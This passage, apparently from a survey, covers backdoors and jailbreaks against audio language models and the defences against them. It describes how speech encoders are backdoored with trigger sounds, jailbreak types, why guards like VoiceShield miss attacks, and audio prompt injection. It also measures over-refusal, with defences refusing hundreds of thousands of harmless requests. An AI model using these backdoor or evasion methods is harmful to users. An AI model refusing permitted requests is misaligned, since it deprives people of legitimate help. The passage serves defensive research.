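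Fortier and colleagues planted backdoors in a small system made of an audio encoder, an adapter and a language model. The trigger was a typewriter click as loud as the speech. When they poisoned the whole system, it wrote a chosen sentence for 99.2% of triggered recordings in one test and labelled 93.7% of them as angry in another. They then kept only the poisoned encoder and trained the other two parts on clean data. The chosen sentence never appeared, but the system still labelled 63.5% of triggered recordings as angry.

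This is probably because the poisoned encoder makes any clip with a click resemble angry speech, so the clean parts label it as angry, which is correct for the input they receive. To write a particular sentence, they would have had to learn to connect the click with that sentence, which clean data doesn't teach them.

An attacker who only wants to sabotage later systems can avoid this problem. Yun, Ronen and Sharif (2026), in *Backdooring Acoustic Foundation Models for Physically Realizable Triggers*, altered two published speech encoders, HuBERT and WavLM, so that an everyday sound such as a siren or a barking dog would disrupt whatever others built on them. The training minimises

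κ × (distance of triggered recordings' vectors from a fixed vector) + (loss on ordinary recordings)

The constant κ balances the two aims. The fixed vector contains nothing about the speech, so any system that receives it has little information to use. The attacker doesn't need the original training data or any knowledge of the later task, but can't choose what the later system will output. Yun and colleagues report that the backdoor survived fine-tuning across nine tasks and also worked with sounds played in the real world. Retraining every part of the system at length can weaken the backdoor, but this takes considerable resources.

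The voice backdoor was easier to remove from Whisper than from Qwen2.5-Omni 3B. In Whisper, its success rate was 55% for one actor and 66% for another, and further training on clean speech cut both to at most 2.3%, even when the new data didn't include the victim. By contrast, Nafez and colleagues found that ordinary fine-tuning left Whisper open to perturbations computed on the public version. In Qwen2.5-Omni 3B, training on European Parliament speeches cut the backdoor's average success rate only from 46% to 32%. Adding the victim's correctly transcribed speech brought it to zero, but a company would have to know or guess whose voice to include.

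The Imperial College team also tried disguising the speaker's voice before transcription, which reduced the attack's success rate to 13% or less. When the attacker included disguised recordings in the training data, the rate rose again to between 53% and 99%. The paper doesn't report how often other people's disguised voices triggered the model trained this way, so the model may have learned to react partly to the disguise.

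In all these experiments, the researchers poisoned the data or model themselves and didn't test how hard it would be to get a poisoned version into someone else's product. For the voice backdoor in Whisper, the attacker would have to persuade a company to install an altered copy of a model that the original publisher offers for free, and to use it without further training. A supplier of specialised recognisers, or an employee who prepares them, could do this much more easily than a stranger who uploads a file.

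## Defences and what they cost ordinary users

Defences against jailbreaks can also make a model refuse harmless requests. *A Survey of Large Audio Language Models* (2026) says that the tendency of safety measures to make a model less useful is a critical challenge in defending against jailbreaks. The benign refusal rate measures part of this loss of usefulness.

### Two defences on ten models

Feng and colleagues repeated their comparison of jailbreaks with two defences in place. VoiceShield is a guard model, a separate classifier that checks each recording and blocks it if it seems malicious. The other is a defensive prompt, a written instruction to refuse harmful requests and answer harmless ones, including fictional and educational requests about sensitive subjects. The table shows attack success rates and refusals of harmless requests, in per cent, averaged over ten open models.

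| | No defence | VoiceShield | Defensive prompt |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Plain harmful request | 7.1 | 4.4 | 0.3 |
| Written jailbreak read aloud | 17.6 | 0.4 | 7.3 |
| Narrative framing | 37.6 | 16.2 | 9.7 |
| Harmful request among harmless tasks | 16.5 | 15.2 | 9.3 |
| 20 voice variants | 45.8 | 44.1 | 9.8 |
| 20 signal edits | 22.3 | 18.9 | 2.2 |
| Average of the six rows above | 24.5 | 16.5 | 6.4 |
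| Harmless requests refused | 17.1 | 30.7 | 46.1 |

Out of 1,000 harmless requests like those in the test, the models would refuse about 171 with no defence, 307 with VoiceShield and 461 with the prompt. These requests are harder than everyday ones because many touch on sensitive subjects, such as a request for a story whose main character uses heroin. The models would probably refuse simple requests, such as setting a timer, much less often.

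Attacks are also much rarer in ordinary use than in a test. Suppose one request in 1,000 were an attack, drawn evenly from the five kinds in the table, and the rest were like the harmless requests in the test. Among a million requests, VoiceShield would stop about 90 attacks that would otherwise have succeeded, and would refuse about 136,000 more harmless requests. The prompt would stop about 203 such attacks and refuse 290,000 more harmless requests. Either defence would therefore refuse 1,400 to 1,500 harmless requests for each attack it stopped. If only a tenth of harmless requests were as sensitive as those in the test, and the defences never blocked the others, the figure would be about 150.

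The prompt increased refusals of harmless requests much more on some models than on others. On Fun-Audio-Chat, these refusals rose from 14% to 26%, while the average attack success rate fell from 17.7% to 4.3%. On Voxtral Small, refusals of harmless requests rose from 1% to 51%. The prompt also made a few attacks more successful. When the harmful request came among harmless tasks, the attack success rate on Voxtral Small rose from 39% to 50%.

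Feng and colleagues did not adapt their attacks to either defence. They also used one neutral, middle-aged male voice for all the harmless requests, so the results don't show how often the defences would refuse a person with a strong accent, an upset caller or someone in a noisy room.

### Why VoiceShield missed the voice variants

In *VoiceSHIELD-Small*, Ranjan, Sharma and colleagues (2026) describe how the guard works. The encoder from a small version of Whisper turns a recording into a sequence of vectors *e*₁ to *e*_T. The guard averages them,

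*h* = (*e*₁ + … + *e*_T) / *T*

and a small neural network estimates from *h* the probability that the recording is malicious. Averaging favours whatever lasts through most of the recording. This may be why VoiceShield did so little against a harmful request surrounded by harmless tasks.

The training data explain more of the pattern. The malicious examples were mostly attempts to attack a voice assistant, for instance by overriding its instructions or extracting a password. VoiceShield stopped nearly all written jailbreaks read aloud, which resemble these examples, but had much less effect on plain requests for dangerous information, which do not. The training recordings were also all in English, whereas most of the voice variants were in other languages. Feng and colleagues attribute the guard's failure to the wide range of voices an attacker can try, but the change of language may have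 mattered as much.

In their own test, Ranjan and colleagues report that VoiceShield wrongly flagged one of 647 safe clips, or 0.15%. On the ten models, it raised refusals of harmless requests by 9 to 17 percentage points. The tests differ in what counts as harmless. Typical safe clips in the guard's own data were requests for the weather or a timer, and a low false alarm rate on those is weak evidence of how the guard would treat a nurse asking about an overdose.

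The one clip that triggered a false alarm had a non-native accent and two people talking at once. A single clip can't show that the guard is biased, but Ranjan and colleagues can't rule out bias because they did not record which accents were in their data. Four of the seven malicious clips that VoiceShield missed had loud background noise, although the paper elsewhere describes all the recordings as studio quality.

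### Guards that listen for more than words

SALMONN-Guard is another guard that examines the sound before the main model receives it. According to *Speech-Audio Compositional Attacks on Multimodal LLMs and Their Mitigation with SALMONN-Guard* (2025), its training data contained 8,545 harmful samples and 1,828 harmless ones, which were included to stop it from labelling everything unsafe. Its developers tested it on requests from sources not used for the training data, which is a fair check on whether it recognises new attacks. But about 82% of the training samples were harmful, whereas most requests in actual use would be harmless, so testing this guard on ordinary speech is especially important.

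Kang, Fang and Li (2026), in *AudioGuard*, split the task in two. One classifier listens for features of the sound, such as gunfire, a scream, a child's voice or the voice of a celebrity. In parallel, Whisper transcribes the speech and a language model checks the text. Rules then combine the scores. A rule might block a recording only if

(score for a celebrity's voice ≥ τ₁) and (score for misinformation ≥ τ₂)

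A company can change the thresholds τ₁ and τ₂, or send a recording to a human reviewer instead of blocking it, without retraining either part.

Across seven sets of recordings, AudioGuard averaged 87.1% accuracy, compared with 74.0% for Gemini 3 and 67.2% for GPT-Audio when Kang and colleagues prompted those models to act as guards. AudioGuard took 1.4 seconds per recording, Gemini 3 took 3.2 and GPT-Audio took 2.5. However, a prediction counted as correct only if the guard labelled both the sound and the content correctly, and for speech the sound label included who was talking. AudioGuard had trained on more than 6,000 celebrity identities. On content alone, it scored 93.6% on the main speech test and Gemini 3 scored 93.4%. Most of AudioGuard's advantage on that test therefore came from recognising voices, which helps against impersonation but does little against most jailbreaks.

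Kang and colleagues included equal numbers of unsafe clips and difficult harmless ones, such as news reports and safety training. These harmless clips test a guard better than requests about the weather would, but the paper reports overall accuracy, not the share of harmless clips that the guard blocked. If half the clips in the main speech test were harmless, AudioGuard's 93.6% accuracy on content could mean that it wrongly flagged anywhere from none to almost 13% of the harmless clips.

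Overlapping background noise lowered AudioGuard's accuracy on speech slightly, from 83.2% to 79.3%. The paper doesn't test emotional speech separately. Since the sound classifier treats screams of distress as a warning sign, a company would need to write its rules carefully to avoid blocking someone calling for help. AudioGuard also did well on recordings from AdvWave, but the attackers had computed those to attack audio-language models, not AudioGuard.

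A filter can check the model's answer as well as the user's request. In JALMBench, Peng and colleagues tested Llama Guard 3 and a Microsoft filter on the models' replies, and found that these typically worked better than the other defences they tried. An attacker can disguise a request with tone, language or noise, but a useful harmful answer still has to contain the harmful information. A filter on answers would not stop an unauthorised tool call unless it also checked tool calls.

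### Cleaning or altering the sound

A computed perturbation depends on fine details of the waveform. Adding random noise or removing noise can disturb those details while leaving the words intelligible. Djanibekov, Mukhituly and colleagues (2025), in *SPIRIT*, measured how this affects ordinary speech, using two sets of audiobook recordings, one with speakers who are harder to transcribe. The table shows Qwen2-Audio's word error rate in per cent and a score from 1 to 10 for its answers to harmless questions.

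| Processing | Easier speakers | Harder speakers | Usefulness |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 2.6 | 5.3 | 6.77 |
| Noise removal | 3.4 | 6.8 | 6.28 |
| Light added noise | 7.3 | 21.3 | 5.96 |
| Strong added noise | 27.9 | 58.1 | 5.25 |

Light noise caused about 5 extra errors per 100 words for speakers who were easier to recognise and 16 for those who were harder, so it would most affect people whom speech recognisers already serve badly. Noise removal caused far fewer extra errors. It also stopped 99.2% of the perturbations that the team had computed against Qwen2-Audio, though the scoring could count an irrelevant or meaningless answer as safe.

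None of those perturbations were designed to withstand noise removal, but an attacker who expected it could prepare for it, as Sadasivan and colleagues did for time shifts. *I am bad* (2025), a study of audio jailbreaks on another model, found that degrading the sound did not reliably weaken a computed perturbation.

*ALMGuard* (Jin, Cao and colleagues, 2025) adds the same sound to every recording to help the model refuse. Jin and colleagues assume that safety training leaves shortcuts in a model, which are input patterns that trigger a refusal. They search for a sound that activates these shortcuts, much as an attacker searches for a universal perturbation, and add it in frequency bands chosen to have little effect on the words.

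The defensive prompt is purely textual, yet it cut the success of voice variants by almost four fifths. This result doesn't fully support the argument by Jin and colleagues that defences borrowed from text models are largely ineffective against attacks designed for audio. The prompt's bigger problem was that it also blocked many harmless requests.

### Changing the model's internal vectors

Djanibekov and colleagues propose to leave the recording alone and repair its effect inside the model. They first find the neurons that respond most strongly to a perturbation δ, by measuring how far each neuron's activation *A* moves on average over the recording:

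sensitivity = average of |*A*(*x* + δ) − *A*(*x*)|

Activation patching replaces the activations of the most sensitive neurons with those from a clean version of the recording. Replacing 5% of the activations in the language model raised the word error rate only from 2.6% to 3.2% for easier speakers and from 5.3% to 5.9% for harder ones. The usefulness score did not fall.

The reported protection, up to 99%, is less certain. The team measured it with replacement activations taken from the original recording, before the attack. A real system would have only the altered recording and would have to use a cleaned copy of it. The team used cleaned copies when measuring usefulness, so the figures for protection and usefulness come from different versions of the defence. The method also takes three times as much computing. The attackers had white-box access to the model but computed their perturbations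 against the undefended version, so the team did not test the defence against an attacker who knew about the patching.

SARSteer pushes the model towards refusal. According to *SARSteer* (2025), the defender gives the model the same speech with and without added text in the style of a refusal. The difference between the resulting internal vectors gives a refusal direction, *v*. Moving every request in this direction would make the model refuse too much, so the defender removes the part of *v* that lies along directions typical of safe requests. During use, the system changes each internal vector *h* to

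*h* + α × (*v* − the part of *v* shared with safe requests)

where α sets the strength of the push.

*AEGIS* (Liao, Chiu and colleagues, 2026) instead pushes the model towards refusal only when a request seems risky. A small classifier in the middle of the model produces a risk score between 0 and 1. If the score exceeds a threshold, it activates extra trained weights in later layers that make refusal more likely. The idea came from an analysis of successful jailbreaks on six models, in which a classifier could still distinguish harmful from harmless inputs using the models' internal vectors, yet the models had almost no probability of starting a refusal. Liao and colleagues conclude that the internal vectors contain information about the risk but that this information doesn't trigger a refusal. However, the harmful and harmless inputs came from different sources, so the classifier may partly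 have been recognising differences between collections of recordings.

### Training on harmful speech

Developers can also apply adversarial training, which Nafez and colleagues used on speech recognisers, to an audio-language model. The aim is to find weights θ with which the model gives the right answer even under the most damaging perturbation:

minimise over θ the average of [ maximum over δ of L( f_θ(*x* + δ), *y* ) ]

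For a harmful request, *y* is a refusal. *Defending Speech-enabled LLMs Against Adversarial Jailbreak Threats* (Alexos, Peri and colleagues, 2025) applied this to a small speech model, using synthetic harmful recordings. Feng and colleagues report in their survey that the result was stronger safety than with standard training, but they give no success or refusal rates.

Adversarial training has one advantage over the methods above, because it keeps training the model on new attacks computed against its current weights. But it prepares the model only for the kinds of change the developer includes, so protection against small perturbations may not extend to a translated request or a role-play. It can also make the model slightly less accurate on clean speech, as it did in TransferBreaker.

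A gentler method trains the model to separate harmful from harmless requests in its internal vectors. In *Reshaping Representation Space to Balance the Safety and Over-rejection* (2025), Yang, Qu and colleagues (not the team behind Chat-Audio Attacks) report that this improved safety while raising wrongful refusals by only 0.88% on average. The method is designed for plain harmful questions, and the researchers warn that jailbreaks and computed audio could still succeed.

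### Six defences on the same model

Liao and colleagues tested several of these methods on Qwen2-Audio. They retrained the ones that needed training on the same data as AEGIS. The attacks came from AJailBench, JALMBench and SACRED, a collection from the SALMONN-Guard paper that includes harmful conversations between several speakers. The last column covers XSTest, a set of harmless requests that sound harmful. All figures are percentages.

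| Defence | Unsafe answers, AJailBench | Unsafe answers, JALMBench | Unsafe answers, SACRED | Harmless requests refused |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 12.6 | 16.7 | 42.5 | 36.8 |
| ALMGuard | 13.1 | 22.7 | 43.6 | 48.8 |
| SARSteer | 4.4 | 6.1 | 26.9 | 78.4 |
| Reshaped internal vectors | 11.6 | 26.3 | 38.7 | 48.1 |
| Transcription by Whisper first | 12.2 | 31.1 | 3.2 | 38.2 |
| Defensive prompt | 9.7 | 27.0 | 33.9 | 48.8 |
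| AEGIS | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.0 | 42.1 |

In these results, the older defences perform much worse than their developers claimed. ALMGuard gave no protection. SARSteer more than doubled refusals of harmless requests, to 78%, despite a step meant to prevent this. A model that refuses so many harmless requests will naturally give fewer unsafe answers too. The method that reshapes internal vectors raised wrongful refusals by 11 percentage points, compared with the 0.88% its developers report.

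But the testers had built the winning method, and they compared the defences on only one model. SARSteer's strength is adjustable, and it might have refused far fewer requests at a lower setting. An independent team should repeat the comparison with each defence at its best setting before anyone rules out the ones that did worse.

Giving the model a transcript worked very well against the multi-speaker conversations and caused few extra refusals. But it nearly doubled unsafe answers on JALMBench, perhaps because Qwen2-Audio understood some harmful requests better from Whisper's text than from the recording. The defensive prompt helped far less here than in the comparison by Feng and colleagues. The prompt used by Roh and colleagues also helped Qwen2-Audio only a little.

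For the AEGIS row, Liao and colleagues trained the defence without the collection they were testing, so the results show that it generalises to some new attacks. It worked less well on Voxtral Small, which still gave unsafe answers to 10.3% of AJailBench requests and 13.2% of JALMBench ones. Averaged over six models, wrongful refusals rose from about 17% to 23% even when training included the tested collections, and on Voxtral Small they rose from 3% to 11%. Liao and colleagues describe the increase as marginal. They acknowledge that they did not test attacks aimed at AEGIS itself. They generated the harmless requests with a speech synthesiser and report no separate results for accents, emotions or background noise.

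### Differences between speakers

The clearest measured gap is between languages. Kang and colleagues trained AudioGuard's text checker only on English, then tested it on translations of the same material. They report F1, which is high only if a classifier catches most unsafe items and most of its alarms are correct.

| Language | Before training | After training |
| --- | --- | --- |
| English | 65.7 | 86.2 |
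| French | 54.7 | 69.2 |
| Arabic | 43.1 | 58.4 |
| Japanese | 42.8 | 57.3 |
| Hindi | 41.5 | 56.2 |

Training in English improved the checker in all 17 languages tested, which the team presents as good news for companies without data in other languages. It also widened the F1 gap between English and Hindi from 24 to 30 points. F1 doesn't show whether Hindi speakers would face more false alarms or whether the checker would miss more harmful speech. Errors in machine translation may account for part of the gap.

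Djanibekov and colleagues report attack success rates on Qwen2-Audio of 76% for a male synthetic voice and 80% and 82% for two female ones. The order was the same on LLaMA-Omni. The difference can't be attributed to gender, because there were only three voices and one came from a different synthesiser. The team doesn't say whether its defence protected some voices better than others.

To show how a defence affects speakers with different accents and emotions, a paper would need to report how often harmless requests from each group are refused, with and without the defence. None of these defence papers does. There is reason to expect differences, because AOR-Bench found that emotion alone changed refusals by a few points in undefended models, and a guard trained mostly on calm studio speech might treat an unusual voice as a warning sign. A suitable test would have real people with different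 accents read the same harmless requests in calm and upset voices, in quiet and noisy rooms. Reliably detecting a rise in refusals from 17% to 22% would take about 1,000 requests per group if each group read different ones, though fewer if all groups read the same list.

### Confirmation, permissions and other measures outside the model

A developer can also limit what happens after an attack succeeds. Asking the user to confirm an action is the best-supported way to do this. Voxtral Mini, which often asked for confirmation, was the most resistant of the three models tested with AudioHijack's command to email the user's calendar. The models differ in other ways, so the confirmation requests may not explain the result, and nobody measured how quickly users would tire of the requests and approve everything.

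Confirmation is safer if the application, rather than the model, asks for it, because an attack that controls the model's reply may also stop it from asking. The application should show the exact action, such as the address that will receive an email. For a device in a shared room, a tap on the screen is better than a spoken "yes", which a bystander could play through a loudspeaker.

Speaker verification could stop a stranger or a television from giving commands, but it can't stop a jailbreak, in which the authorised user is the attacker, or an instruction hidden in a file the user uploaded. Hwang and colleagues also showed that attackers can imitate enrolled speakers. Limiting the number of attempts would make this harder, but a voice match alone is poor protection for a bank account.

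The argument for limiting an assistant's tools is based more on logic than on experiment. An assistant that summarises recordings doesn't need to send email, and if the application gives it no way to do so, an attacker who hijacks its reply can't make it send any. The attacker could still falsify the summary. Ordinary users lose little if the removed tools have nothing to do with their request, but a general assistant is useful partly because it can combine tools.

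The natural rule against audio prompt injection is that a model should treat supplied recordings as data, not as commands, but written warnings did little to stop AudioHijack. Software outside the model could enforce the rule more firmly, for example by switching off all tools while the model processes a stranger's file. The AudioHijack experiments did not test this restriction, so its effect on attacks and on legitimate tasks remains unmeasured.

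Ranjan and colleagues recommend using VoiceShield as one of several layers, logging its scores and sending borderline recordings to a person. They did not test this arrangement. A reviewer could approve harmless requests that VoiceShield would otherwise block, but the user would have to wait, and a stranger would hear the recording. That may be acceptable for a large bank transfer, but the delay alone would make it impractical for most requests in a live conversation.
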